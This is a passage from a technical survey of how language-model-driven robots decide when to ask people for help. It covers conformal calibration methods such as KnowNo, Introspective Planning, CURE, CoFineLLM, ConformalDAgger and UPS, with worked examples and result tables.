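The 85% in this guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. A robot uses one set for a long time, and if that set has too many easy scenarios, the threshold will be too strict.

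The share of new scenarios in which the prediction set contains the right option depends on the calibration set. Across calibration sets of N scenarios, this share follows a Beta(N + 1 − v, v) distribution if no scores tie, where v is (N + 1) times the error level, rounded down. With 400 scenarios and an error level of 15%, v is 60 and the distribution is Beta(341, 60). The average share is 85%, but nearly half of calibration sets give less, and one in a hundred gives less than about 81%.

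Ren and colleagues wanted 99% confidence that their one calibration set would reach the 85% target. This requires a stricter working error level, one that puts 99% of the Beta distribution above 85%. The largest v that achieves this is 44, which corresponds to a working level of about 11% and the 357th smallest score. The expected share of covered scenarios then rises to 89%, so the robot will usually ask for help more often than an 85% target requires. A larger calibration set reduces these extra requests. With 4,000 scenarios, a working level of nearly 14% would give the same confidence.

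### Plans with several steps

An 85% guarantee for each step would fall to 61% for a three-step plan if the steps were independent. The rank argument also fails within a plan, because each step changes the situation the robot faces at the next one.

KnowNo therefore treats each complete plan as one calibration example and scores it by the lowest confidence the right option received at any step. If the right options scored 0.90, 0.40 and 0.80, the plan scores 0.40. KnowNo then calculates the threshold from these minimums as before. In 85% of new plans, the lowest-scoring right option passes the threshold, so every right option does.

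The robot can apply this threshold at each step without knowing the later ones. As long as each set contains the right option, the robot or the person picks it, and the plan proceeds as the calibration assumed. But the lowest value across the steps tends to fall as plans get longer, which lowers the threshold and leaves more options to ask about at every step.

### Silent mistakes and bad questions

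The error level covers two different failures. In the first, the set contains only one option and it is wrong, so the robot puts the metal bowl in the microwave without asking. In the second, several options remain but all of them are wrong. The robot asks the person to choose among them, and the person can see that none fits and stop the robot before it acts.

The guarantee limits the total rate of the two kinds of failure, but not the share of each. That share can be estimated from results in *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024), which tested KnowNo on 200 kitchen tasks, some of them hazardous, with two language models and a target success rate of 85%. KnowNo succeeded in 84.5% of tasks with each model. With GPT-3.5, the robot acted without asking in only 6% of tasks, and at most 27% of those actions were wrong. With GPT-4 Turbo, those figures rose to 22.5% and at most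 35%.

The robot therefore made a mistake without asking for help in at most 2% of all tasks with the weaker model and at most 8% with the stronger one. These are upper limits because the published rate seems to include lucky guesses at ambiguous instructions. Even so, two robots with the same guarantee and success rate can differ in how often they make such mistakes.

A lucky guess also counts as a success in KnowNo's own tests. One kitchen scenario had two drawers, and a Coke and a Sprite on the counter. The instruction was to put "the soda" in "the drawer". The prediction set contained only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer. That happened to be what the user wanted, but Ren and colleagues point out that the language model was biased towards the top drawer. If the user had meant the middle drawer, the robot would have used the wrong one without asking.

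### Dangerous scenarios can do worse than the average

The guarantee is also an average over scenarios, so a robot can meet its target while failing in most of the dangerous ones. Suppose it receives 1,000 instructions, of which 50 are dangerous because they involve a microwave or a stove. If it gets 846 of the 950 ordinary ones right but only 5 of the 50 dangerous ones, its overall success rate is 85.1%, which meets the target.

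*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes the general version of this problem, in which a method can cover too few cases in one group and too many in another while the average stays correct. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that an exact guarantee for each individual case is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise, so a better formula cannot remove the problem entirely.

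Engineers can get a guarantee for groups they choose beforehand, a compromise that *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) discusses. For a kitchen robot, they could calibrate one threshold for tasks that involve heat and another for everything else. Finding enough examples is difficult. For an error level of 1%, the formula for k requires at least 99 calibration scenarios from the heat group. With fewer, k is larger than the number of scores, and the robot has to keep every option and always ask for help to preserve the guarantee.

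When Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo only on safety-critical scenarios, it succeeded in 83% of them, close to the target. But 64% of its prediction sets contained an unsafe option, compared with 7% on the mixed tasks. The robot often asked the person to choose between a safe action and a harmful one, so safety depended on the person's attention. The method also counts all failures equally, so starting a fire is treated as no worse than bringing the wrong soft drink.

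### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on three real robot setups and compared it with other methods on two of them. In one, an arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a simulated user's preferences. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched items, put them in drawers or threw them away. The main baseline, Simple Set, uses the same confidence values without calibration, adding options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a target. The researchers tuned that target in simulation so that both methods would produce the same number of correct plans, which makes their help rates comparable.

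| Experiment | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Table sorting | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Table sorting | No help | 41% | 38% | – |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | – |

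KnowNo met its targets of 75% correct plans for sorting and 85% in the kitchen. Help nearly doubled the number of completed sorting tasks. But about a quarter of the plans were still wrong, and the arm asked for help in 46 of its 50 trials. Answering that often leaves a person little time for anything else, even if each answer is quick.

Many of those questions were necessary because the researchers had made the task ambiguous on purpose. The prompt listed the user's opinion of only 10 of the 28 foods, and the robot could not work out the rest by reasoning. How often the robot asked also depended on the type of ambiguity. In simulation, it asked in 18% of trials when the instructions used unusual names for objects, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, and in 69% when they used vague directions, such as "next to".

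Judging whether a robot asks for help too often therefore requires comparing its help rate with the share of instructions that were unclear.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The guarantee covers the choice of a step from a list. Four conditions have to hold before a correct choice becomes a completed task.

The first is correct perception, because the language model works only from its list of objects. In the sorting experiment, the object detector often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so the researchers avoided putting them on the table together. If the detector had listed the metal bowl as plastic, the robot could have placed it in the microwave with high confidence.

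The robot must also be able to carry out the step. In the kitchen, its movements succeeded about 86% of the time, which explains why 87% of plans were correct but only 76% of tasks were completed. For some hard actions, including putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, the researchers gave the robot the objects' positions and used a scripted movement. On the sorting table, they stuck clear tape to the toy doughnut and waffle so that the suction gripper could hold them. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead calibrates a threshold on complete runs of a movement policy, so that failed movements count as well.

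The person also has to answer correctly, and the experiments assumed that they always did. If the kitchen robot asks in 67% of tasks and the person picks the wrong option once in twenty questions, about three more tasks in every hundred will fail.

Finally, new scenarios must come from the same source as the calibration scenarios, because otherwise the ranks are not equally likely. A robot that moves from an office kitchen to a family home no longer meets this condition. Ren and colleagues suggest collecting calibration examples from the robot's actual user. Labeling 400 examples took them about an hour and a half for single steps and four hours for longer plans. Adjusting the threshold as conditions change requires other methods, such as continual recalibration.

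### A harder set of kitchen tasks

KnowNo's tests used scenes with only a few objects, and mostly short instructions. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) provides 1,000 pairs of longer kitchen tasks to test whether such methods can tell clear instructions from ambiguous ones. One pair is set in a kitchen with one ceramic mug and one glass mug. In the clear version, the robot must make coffee and pour it into "a ceramic mug". In the ambiguous version, the instruction is just "a mug", so the robot should ask which one.

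Ivanova and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on 100 examples and tested it with four language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. The robot typically asked for help either nearly always or nearly never, and its prediction sets were usually about the same size for both versions of a task. In most cases, a simpler method, in which the language model labels its own answer "certain" or "uncertain", captured the user's intention better. They suspect that GPT models in particular give their first choice far too much confidence, so only one option passes the threshold.

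They checked their version of KnowNo by running it on 300 of the original kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5. It succeeded on 79% of the tasks and asked for help on 80%, which they consider consistent with the original results. They suspect that KnowNo's earlier scores were due in large part to simple and uniform tasks, but note that the scores from the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable.

The poor results on the new tasks are consistent with the mathematical guarantee, because a robot that always asks meets any success target, however badly it distinguishes clear instructions from vague ones. Ivanova and colleagues judged the sets by looking for keywords, so their coverage figures are not a direct test of the guarantee. But their results show that the guarantee does little to ensure that a robot asks at the right moments. These language models are all several generations old, and stronger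 ones might be better at telling clear instructions from vague ones.

### Reasoning about the instruction first (Introspective Planning)

Liang and colleagues tried to reduce needless questions by having the language model explain which options fit an instruction before it scores them. Their method, Introspective Planning, starts with a library of 400 worked examples. In each, a person marks the valid options and the language model explains why they are valid. Because the model already has the answers, its explanations are less likely to justify a wrong choice.

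When a new instruction arrives, the computer finds the three library examples with the most similar wording and adds them to the prompt. For the bowl, these might include an example explaining that a metal tray must not go into a microwave. The language model then reasons about the new options in the same way. In the direct version, it lists the options it considers valid, and the robot asks for help if more than one is listed. In the conformal version, the computer scores the options after the reasoning and applies a calibrated threshold, as KnowNo does.

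Liang and colleagues also introduced measures that separate good questions from bad ones:

- The overask rate is the share of clear instructions about which the robot asks anyway.
- The overstep rate is the share of the robot's unassisted decisions that are wrong or overconfident.
- The unsafe rate is the share of all tasks in which the robot decides on an unsafe action without asking.
- The exact set rate is the share of tasks in which the prediction set contains all the valid options and no others.

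They report these figures for GPT-4 Turbo on the 200 mixed kitchen tasks:

| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective Planning, conformal | Introspective Planning, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Help rate | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Overask rate | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Overstep rate | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Unsafe rate | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Exact set rate | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |

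KnowNo asked for help on about half of the clear instructions. One reason is that it uses the same threshold for clear and ambiguous instructions. The threshold must be low enough to keep the right option when an ambiguous instruction splits the confidence several ways, but this can also let an extra option pass when the instruction is clear. If the planner reasons before assigning confidence, it gives less to options that make no sense, which allows a higher threshold.

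The direct version did better than both conformal versions on every measure except the help rate, where lower is not necessarily better because many of the tasks required a question. Its success rate was higher partly because the conformal versions were calibrated to meet the 85% target, not to exceed it by much. But the direct version offers no guarantee, and an engineer cannot adjust it to ask more or less often. The unsafe rates correspond to two, three and one tasks out of 200, too few to rank the methods.

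Even plain prompting, with neither a library nor a threshold, had an overask rate of 3.8%. It succeeded in 82.5% of tasks, almost as many as KnowNo, with a help rate of 63%. GPT-4 Turbo recognised most clear instructions as clear when asked to list the valid options, so most of KnowNo's needless questions with that model came from how KnowNo turned the model's confidence into a set.

But on safety-critical scenarios, plain prompting succeeded only 55% of the time, compared with 83% for KnowNo and 93% for direct Introspective Planning. The direct version included an unsafe option in only 6% of its sets.

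Introspective Planning depends on having relevant examples. On a related set of kitchen tasks without the extra hazards, the direct version with GPT-4 Turbo had a success rate of 99.5% on familiar kinds of task and 92% on new objects and instructions, compared with 83% and 85% for KnowNo. The library does not have to be large, since performance stopped improving at about 200 examples. The longer prompts roughly doubled the cost of using the language model.

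### Separating the sources of doubt (CURE)

A language model may have low confidence because the instruction is vague, because the task is new, or because the plan often fails even when it is clear and familiar. Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate these three things separately. Their method, CURE, combines them as

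U = 1 − (1 − 0.6 × A) × p + 30 × D

where U is the overall uncertainty, A is the ambiguity of the instruction from 0 to 1, p is the expected success rate of the plan, and D is a measure of unfamiliarity. A small neural network estimates A and p. It learns from earlier tasks with labels for whether the instruction was ambiguous and whether the robot succeeded.

The unfamiliarity measure, D, is the distance between the outputs of two more networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second is trained to reproduce the first one's output on known tasks. The outputs differ more on new kinds of tasks because the second network was not trained on them. Like ensemble disagreement, D detects a lack of training data, but it needs only one trained network.

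For example, suppose a plan has an expected success rate of 0.9 and a D of 0.002. If the instruction is clear, U is 1 − 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.16. If it is fully ambiguous, U rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.06 = 0.70. With any threshold between these values, the robot would ask for help only when the instruction is ambiguous.

Yin, Bai and colleagues test how well such a score ranks tasks. They hand the most uncertain tasks to a person, who they assume always succeeds, and measure how fast the overall success rate rises as the person takes on more tasks. They scale the result so that 0 means handing over tasks at random and 1 means handing over all the failures first.

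| Method | Kitchen tasks | Tabletop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| KnowNo's confidence in its best option | 0.395 | 0.351 |
| CURE without unfamiliarity | 0.483 | 0.703 |
| CURE | 0.534 | 0.732 |

CURE ranked the tasks better in both settings. Most of the gain came from the estimates of ambiguity and success, and a little came from the unfamiliarity measure. Replacing half of the ambiguity estimate with a direct question to the language model raised the kitchen score slightly further, to 0.547.

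The comparison favours CURE in one respect, because its network was trained on the outcomes of similar tasks, while KnowNo's confidence values were not based on any such training. It also uses only KnowNo's confidence in the best option, not its prediction sets. Introspective Planning scored just 0.005 on the kitchen tasks, possibly because it succeeded so often that there were few failures to rank, so a low score on this measure doesn't necessarily mean that a robot performs its tasks badly.

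Yin, Bai and colleagues say CURE's score would need a further calibration step to match actual success rates, so it can't be read as a probability of failure. The network also has to be retrained for each new set of tasks. Until someone supplies new training data, its uncertainty on unseen tasks stays high and the robot keeps asking for help.

### Training the model to leave fewer options (CoFineLLM)

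KnowNo takes the language model as it is and calibrates a threshold afterwards. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2026), in *CoFineLLM*, instead train the model so that fewer options pass the threshold in the first place. Training minimises

loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty

The ordinary loss raises the model's confidence in the right option. The penalty applies only when the prediction set contains both the right option and at least one wrong option. It equals the amount by which the highest-scoring wrong option exceeds the threshold.

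If the threshold is 0.30 and the model gives the right option a confidence of 0.55 and a wrong one 0.40, the penalty is about 0.10. Once the wrong option falls below 0.30, the penalty disappears and the robot no longer needs to ask. If the right option is below the threshold, there is almost no penalty, and training focuses on finding the right answer. Because the model's confidence changes during training, the training process recalculates the threshold at regular intervals. Engineers then calibrate the finished model in the usual way, so the guarantee still applies.

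Wang and colleagues trained a small language model, Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, to guide a simulated robot around a grid. Its missions were instructions such as "pick up the yellow ball", and its six possible actions included turning left and going forward. They compared CoFineLLM with ordinary training, which leaves out the penalty:

| Target for correct missions | Steps with a question, ordinary | Steps with a question, CoFineLLM | Missions without any question, ordinary | Missions without any question, CoFineLLM |
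|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60.0% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41.2% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 37.8% | 38.3% |

Before any training, the model kept all six actions at every step and asked every time. Ordinary training therefore removed most of the questions, and the penalty removed some of the rest. The penalty's benefit shrank as the reliability target rose and almost vanished at 96%. The table also shows that raising the target from 85% to 95% made CoFineLLM's robot ask nearly ten times as often.

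At the 95% target, both models completed 98.7% of missions correctly with help, so even CoFineLLM asked for help more than the target required. In another 80 missions with a different grid and new objects, such as traffic cones and fire hydrants, CoFineLLM asked at 6.0% of steps and the model with ordinary training asked at 11.7%. Both stayed above the 95% target, although the rank argument no longer guaranteed it.

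These missions usually name the object and its colour, so most questions came from the small model's weak planning rather than gaps in the instructions. Few users would want to tell a robot whether to turn left or go forward, so better training is the right way to remove these questions. But if the instruction is "Place the bowl in the microwave" and there are several bowls, the same penalty could teach the model to favour the one users most often mean. This would lower the help rate by replacing some necessary questions with guesses. Wang and colleagues did not test deliberately vague instructions.

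## Keeping requests calibrated while the robot learns (ConformalDAgger and UPS)

KnowNo's guarantee holds only while new tasks resemble the ones in its calibration set. A robot that learns during deployment breaks this condition, because each round of retraining changes both its confidence and the situations it encounters. Its surroundings may change too, for example when someone moves a peg.

The expert can also start doing the task differently. Suppose a person has taught a robot arm to wipe a whiteboard in straight strokes and later decides that zigzags clean better. The board and sponge look the same, so the models in an ensemble still all predict a straight stroke, and a robot that asks for help only when they disagree won't ask.

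ConformalDAgger deals with this by updating the robot's uncertainty estimate each time the expert acts while the robot is working. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues designed it mainly for experts who change their behaviour (*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, 2024). UPS, a method for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, instead recalibrates between rounds of learning and chooses what kind of help to request.

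### An interval around the robot's action

ConformalDAgger surrounds each action the robot proposes with an interval that should usually contain the expert's action. If the robot plans to move its gripper to the 30 cm mark and the margin on each side is 1 cm, the interval runs from 29 to 31 cm. When the expert acts, the computer checks whether the expert's action lies inside. After a miss it widens the margin, and after a hit it narrows it slightly:

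new margin = old margin + (γ / p) × (miss − α)

Here "miss" is 1 if the expert's action was outside the interval and 0 if it was inside, α is the target miss rate, and γ sets the step size. If the expert doesn't act, the margin doesn't change.

Dividing the change by p, the probability of seeing the expert's action at that step, corrects for missing feedback. If the expert acts at one step in five, each observed action represents five steps, so the change is five times as large.

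The robot requests help when the interval's overall width exceeds a threshold, τ. In the following invented example, only one margin matters, and the robot requests help when that margin exceeds 2.5 cm. The margin starts at 1 cm, α is 10%, γ is 0.2 cm, and the expert acts unprompted at 20% of steps.

| Step | The expert's action | p | Change | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unprompted, 0.4 cm from the robot's | 0.2 | −0.10 cm | 0.90 cm |
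| 2 | None | 0.2 | none | 0.90 cm |
| 3 | Unprompted, 3 cm from the robot's | 0.2 | +0.90 cm | 1.80 cm |
| 4 | Unprompted, 3 cm from the robot's | 0.2 | +0.90 cm | 2.70 cm |
| 5 | On request, 3 cm from the robot's | 1 | +0.18 cm | 2.88 cm |
| 6 | On request, 1 cm from the robot's | 1 | −0.02 cm | 2.86 cm |

At a given p, a miss widens the margin nine times as much as a hit narrows it, so the margin holds steady when one action in ten is a miss. Two misses were enough to start the requests. Stopping them takes much longer, because p is 1 while the robot is asking and each hit removes only 0.02 cm. The robot would need another 18 hits before it worked alone again. The extra requests give it plenty of data if the expert has changed, but they waste the expert's time if the two corrections were slips.

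The width of the interval depends only on recent comparisons with the expert, not on what the camera shows now. ConformalDAgger therefore responds to the robot's recent errors but cannot detect that the robot is about to enter an unfamiliar situation. After the expert's actions have fallen inside the interval many times in a row, the interval is narrow, and the robot will not ask for help with a new obstacle until the expert has corrected it there. Ensemble disagreement can detect an unfamiliar situation but does not track whether the robot has been wrong recently.

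### What the guarantee covers

Zhao and colleagues prove that the average miss rate approaches α over time, whatever the order of events. If γ stays constant, the gap between the two after T steps is at most

(B / γ + 1 / p) / T

where B is the largest possible error and p is the lowest probability of feedback at any step. With errors of up to 5 cm and the other numbers as in the example, the gap is at most 30 / T. After 3,000 steps, the miss rate is within one percentage point of the 10% target. After 100 steps, the formula allows a miss rate of up to 40%. ConformalDAgger resets its margins at the start of every episode, so a robot with short tasks never reaches the large values of T at which the guarantee becomes useful. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite and rely on their experiments to show that the method works in practice.

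The result is also an average over the random times when feedback arrives. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) state this for the same family of updates in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, and their own bound also loosens as feedback becomes rarer.

Intervals that meet their target on average can still miss many times in a row. Zhao and colleagues tested their update on Amazon share prices, revealing the true price at only 10% of steps. With one of the forecasting models, the intervals contained 90.2% of the prices, close to the 90% target, but the longest series of consecutive misses averaged nearly 29. For a robot that acts 15 times a second, a series that long would last almost two seconds.

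Even after a hit, the robot's action may be unsafe, because a small difference from the expert's action can be dangerous when there is little room for error. EnsembleDAgger's discrepancy rule has the same limitation.

### When the expert moves the goal

In the main simulation, a robot carried a cup to the place preferred by the expert, which was a short program. After ten noisy demonstrations, each method attempted the task twice in each of 15 rounds and was retrained after every round. The expert supplied its action at a random 20% of steps, and the robot could request more. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment five times.

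While the expert kept the same goal, the methods behaved similarly and requested little help beyond the 20%. When the expert switched to a new goal at round 5, ConformalDAgger's interventions rose immediately to about 60% of steps, while EnsembleDAgger's stayed near 30%. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 40% and settled at 20%. EnsembleDAgger's reached 100% and settled at 40%, but its "interval" was three standard deviations of the networks' outputs and wasn't designed to contain the expert's action. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy was also closer to the expert's new behaviour. LazyDAgger requested more help than ConformalDAgger.

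ConformalDAgger also adapted faster than EnsembleDAgger when the expert moved the goal in three smaller steps. It was built to handle changes in the expert's behaviour, and it had no clear advantage when the robot's starting position changed instead.

The threshold τ still has to be picked by hand, but the online update makes its exact value matter less. The researchers chose τ so that the robot would ask a few questions before the change, but not too many. At half that value, both ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger detected the new goal, but they asked for help 70–80% of the time in the first round. At one and a half times the chosen value, EnsembleDAgger failed to detect the change. ConformalDAgger worked with values up to two and a half times as large as the chosen one, but at three times it risked never asking for help.

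More feedback sometimes made ConformalDAgger's calibration worse. When the expert acted unprompted at 50% or 90% of steps and never changed its goal, the many hits narrowed the margins too far, and the miss rate rose above the target.

### From straight strokes to zigzags

The whiteboard example comes from Zhao and colleagues' experiment with a real arm. A person gave 50 demonstrations of erasing a marker line in a straight path, then either continued that way or switched to zigzags. The arm did the task 25 times before the researchers retrained its diffusion policy. An interface also requested help at random, with 20% probability, and the person steered for 16 steps each time they took over.

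With the unchanged expert, the arm's uncertainty rose a little because hand-steered corrections are never perfectly consistent, but it stayed below the threshold. With the zigzag expert, the uncertainty crossed the threshold about halfway through the wipe shown in the paper, and the arm began to request help. SafeDAgger and EnsembleDAgger increased their requests only slightly. LazyDAgger requested help in a similar pattern, but not in every run, so it collected less data. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's arm drew a more distinct zigzag than the others.

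That last comparison was judged by eye, without a success rate. The EnsembleDAgger in this test also drew three samples from a single diffusion policy instead of using a real ensemble. Such samples differ mostly where the demonstrations differed, so their disagreement is a poor measure of missing data.

In another simulation, a robot had to fit a ring over a peg, sometimes after the researchers had moved the peg. ConformalDAgger made more requests than the other methods, and its policy then succeeded more often without help. It also collected more data, so the higher success rate does not show that it asked at better moments.

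### A reason to leave the threshold alone

If recalibration makes the threshold follow the robot's current scores, the robot can keep asking for help at the same rate however much it improves, as with ThriftyDAgger's rolling quantiles. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, therefore set their threshold once and keep it.

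The CRSAIL method measures how far a state is from the nearest states the expert has labelled. It sets the threshold for requesting help at a high quantile of these distances for the first version of the policy. As labelled data accumulate, the distances shrink, fewer states exceed the fixed threshold, and requests dwindle. Recalibrating the threshold periodically largely prevented this decline.

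On simulated robots, CRSAIL matched or exceeded the expert's score with up to 96% fewer labels than DAgger and up to 65% fewer than earlier selective methods. But the robot finishes each run alone and the expert labels the unfamiliar states afterwards, so CRSAIL reduces labelling effort without preventing failures during the run. It would also miss the zigzags, since every state on the whiteboard is already familiar. A fixed threshold suits a consistent teacher, but an adaptive one is better when the teacher's habits change.

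### Acting, asking or requesting a demonstration (UPS)

A zigzag expert has to show the robot what to do, but a person who has given a vague instruction only has to answer a question. UPS, short for uncertainty-aware policy steering, is the method that Yuan and colleagues tested on the arm with the "clean" and "dirty" bins, and it separates these cases as follows:

1. The robot's diffusion policy proposes ten different sequences of actions.
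2. A world model predicts what the cameras would see after each one.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, such as "the robot places the cup in the left bin". The computer merges sentences with the same meaning.
4. The computer adds the option "none of the above".
5. A second vision-language model, the verifier, estimates how likely each option is to be what the user wants, and the computer keeps the options that pass a calibrated threshold.

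If a single outcome remains, the robot carries out those actions. If several options remain, it asks the user a question, rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and checks the options again. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot lacks the skill and requests an intervention. The robot goes through these steps two or three times per task, for example once before grasping the cup and once before placing it.

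KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whichever step it chooses. UPS drops that assumption, because its options describe what the policy is predicted to achieve. It also avoids asking for help when the policy's movements vary but all succeed, a case where ensemble disagreement would trigger a request.

Whether the robot diagnoses a missing skill depends partly on chance. If a policy produces a good plan one time in five, ten independent samples will contain no good plan about 11% of the time, and the robot will request a demonstration of something it can already do.

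### Calibrating the verifier

Yuan and colleagues calibrated the verifier on 80 instructions per task, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. As in KnowNo, the score for a whole task comes from its worst step. But UPS requires the set to contain every acceptable option, whereas KnowNo requires only one. If one were enough, a robot told to put the cup in "a bin" could choose the left bin, and that guess would count as correct under the guarantee even if the user had meant the right-hand bin.

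This stricter rule forces the threshold down to 50% or lower when it has to keep two acceptable options, because they can't both have a probability above 50%. The rule works only if the verifier splits its confidence fairly between the acceptable options and gives little to the rest, but vision-language models tend to favour one option too strongly.

UPS therefore has the model list what the user might mean before it judges the options. Suppose a user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten plans end in the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the model picks that hole and ignores the possibility that the user is left-handed. With UPS, it first gives a probability to each intention and then judges the options under each one. With invented numbers:

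| | User means right (60%) | User means left (40%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-hand hole | 95% | 5% | 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% = 59% |
| None of the above | 5% | 95% | 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 95% = 41% |

With a threshold of 35%, both options remain, so the robot asks which hole the user means. If the user answers "left", nearly all the probability moves to "none of the above". The answer shows that the robot needs a demonstration, which takes the user more effort than answering a question, and the robot requests one.

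On 40 test instructions per task, this method reached the 85% target with fewer needless questions than the alternatives. When the model reasoned step by step about the instruction, it treated nearly every instruction as ambiguous and often asked a question almost every time. Probabilities that the model wrote out as numbers also worked better than the probabilities of its output letters, which KnowNo uses. The letter probabilities favoured certain options and left out others that were equally valid.

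### Learning from the interventions

When the robot requests an intervention, a person steers it through the task while the policy keeps computing the actions it would have taken. The computer records the difference. If the policy would have moved the gripper 2 cm forward and the person moves it 2 cm forward and 1 cm left, the difference is 1 cm left. A small network learns to predict these differences, and a classifier learns when to apply them. This method, called residual learning, leaves the original policy unchanged.

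In the next round, only half of the ten proposals include the learned correction, so that the robot keeps its old skills. Yuan and colleagues then recalibrate the verifier, because the corrections change which outcomes appear among the options.

They compared UPS with HG-DAgger and EnsembleDAgger on the same number of recorded interventions, with residual learning for all three. They also included Forewarn, an earlier system that chooses among imagined outcomes with an uncalibrated verifier. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

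| Method | Cup, clear instruction | Cup, ambiguous | Simulated nut, clear | Simulated nut, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 35% | 35% | 45% | 25% |
| Forewarn | 80% | 50% | 65% | 0% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 40% | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| HG-DAgger | 50% | 55% | 60% | 45% |
| UPS, before residual learning | 85% | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| UPS, after residual learning | 90% | 80% | 70% | 65% |

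Most of the gain on clear instructions came from choosing among ten imagined outcomes, which Forewarn also does. The two DAgger methods could not choose among outcomes or ask what an ambiguous instruction meant, so the table does not isolate the effect of deciding when to intervene. Residual learning added 5 to 15 percentage points to UPS, or one to three trials out of 20.

UPS also required less steering. The person was in control for the following average share of each run:

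| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block into a hole | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Simulated nut onto a peg | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

On the block task, UPS and HG-DAgger were almost equal, but HG-DAgger also needs someone to watch every run. On the other hand, counting each question as one time step understates the effort of answering it.

The 85% guarantee covers the verifier's choice among the descriptions. Yuan and colleagues assume that the world model and the descriptions are correct, so an over-optimistic prediction can get a bad plan approved. They attribute the weaker results on the nut and block tasks to the difficulty of predicting precise contact.

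### Errors that nobody corrects

When the robot makes a mistake confidently, a human usually doesn't correct it, as with the hazards that Liu and colleagues' monitor misses. The mistake therefore provides no evidence for updating the policy or the threshold.

Yuan and colleagues' results for the cup task show how this can develop. Before residual learning, the robot needed help in nine of the 40 trials. It asked for help in six of them and confidently carried out a wrong plan in the other three. After residual learning, it needed help in six trials, but it never asked and confidently carried out a wrong plan in each. The overall success rate rose from 75% to 85%, and those six trials were the only remaining failures. The simulated nut task did not follow this pattern. The robot asked for help in nine of the 15 trials where it needed help before residual learning, and in six of ten afterward.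 All these counts are small.

Recalibration gives UPS some protection because people label every calibration scenario, including those where the verifier is confident. But the residual network learns only from interventions the robot requested, so confident errors can change the threshold without correcting the robot's movements.

ConformalDAgger avoids the problem because the robot has a 20% chance of receiving feedback at each step, however confident it is. When the expert switches to zigzags, the first correction comes after five steps on average. With a 1% chance, it would take 100 steps on average, which could be the whole task. With no such feedback, a robot with a narrow interval would never ask or update, and the bound on its miss rate would be infinite.

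The researchers generated this feedback artificially in their experiments. Real supervisors step in when they see trouble. If they act mainly when the robot is wrong, nearly all the feedback is misses, so the intervals grow too wide and the robot asks too often. If they have stopped watching because the robot seems reliable, the true p is close to zero, whatever value the engineer entered.

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study the extreme case, in which a system sees the right answer only when it asks and never after it acts. Their system asks at random moments. Over T decisions, it asks in about 1 / ∛T of them, which is about 100 times in 1,000 decisions and 10,000 times in a million. It uses the answers to estimate how well every possible threshold would have done, including on decisions it did not ask about.

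The guarantee, however, is weak over short periods. With six candidate thresholds and a target of 95%, the formula guarantees that the prediction sets contain the right answer at least about 58% of the time over 1,000 decisions, and 91% over a million. These figures count every request as a failure, and actual coverage in the experiments was higher. Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing when to ask, for example by confidence, cannot improve on random requests in the worst case. Robots rarely face the worst case, so confidence is still worth using, but it cannot replace the random checks. The proof also assumes that the system's actions don't affect what it encounters next, but a robot can change its own situation, for example by knocking over a cup.

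Random checks find rare errors slowly. If a robot makes a particular confident error once in 200 decisions and a person checks 5% of decisions at random, a check will catch that error about once in 4,000 decisions. Checking 20% would catch it about once in 1,000, but the person would have to review four times as many decisions, most of which the robot would have got right.

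## Help requests from vision-language-action models (INSIGHT)

A vision-language-action model (VLA) goes straight from images and an instruction to movement, so it has no planning stage at which the robot could offer a person a short list of options. UPS addresses this by having other models describe the likely outcomes in words. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) uses the probabilities that the VLA already computes as it generates a movement, and trains a small second network to learn which patterns of probabilities mean that the robot needs help. The paper tests this method on π0-FAST, an openly available VLA.

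### Why a string of movement tokens is hard to judge

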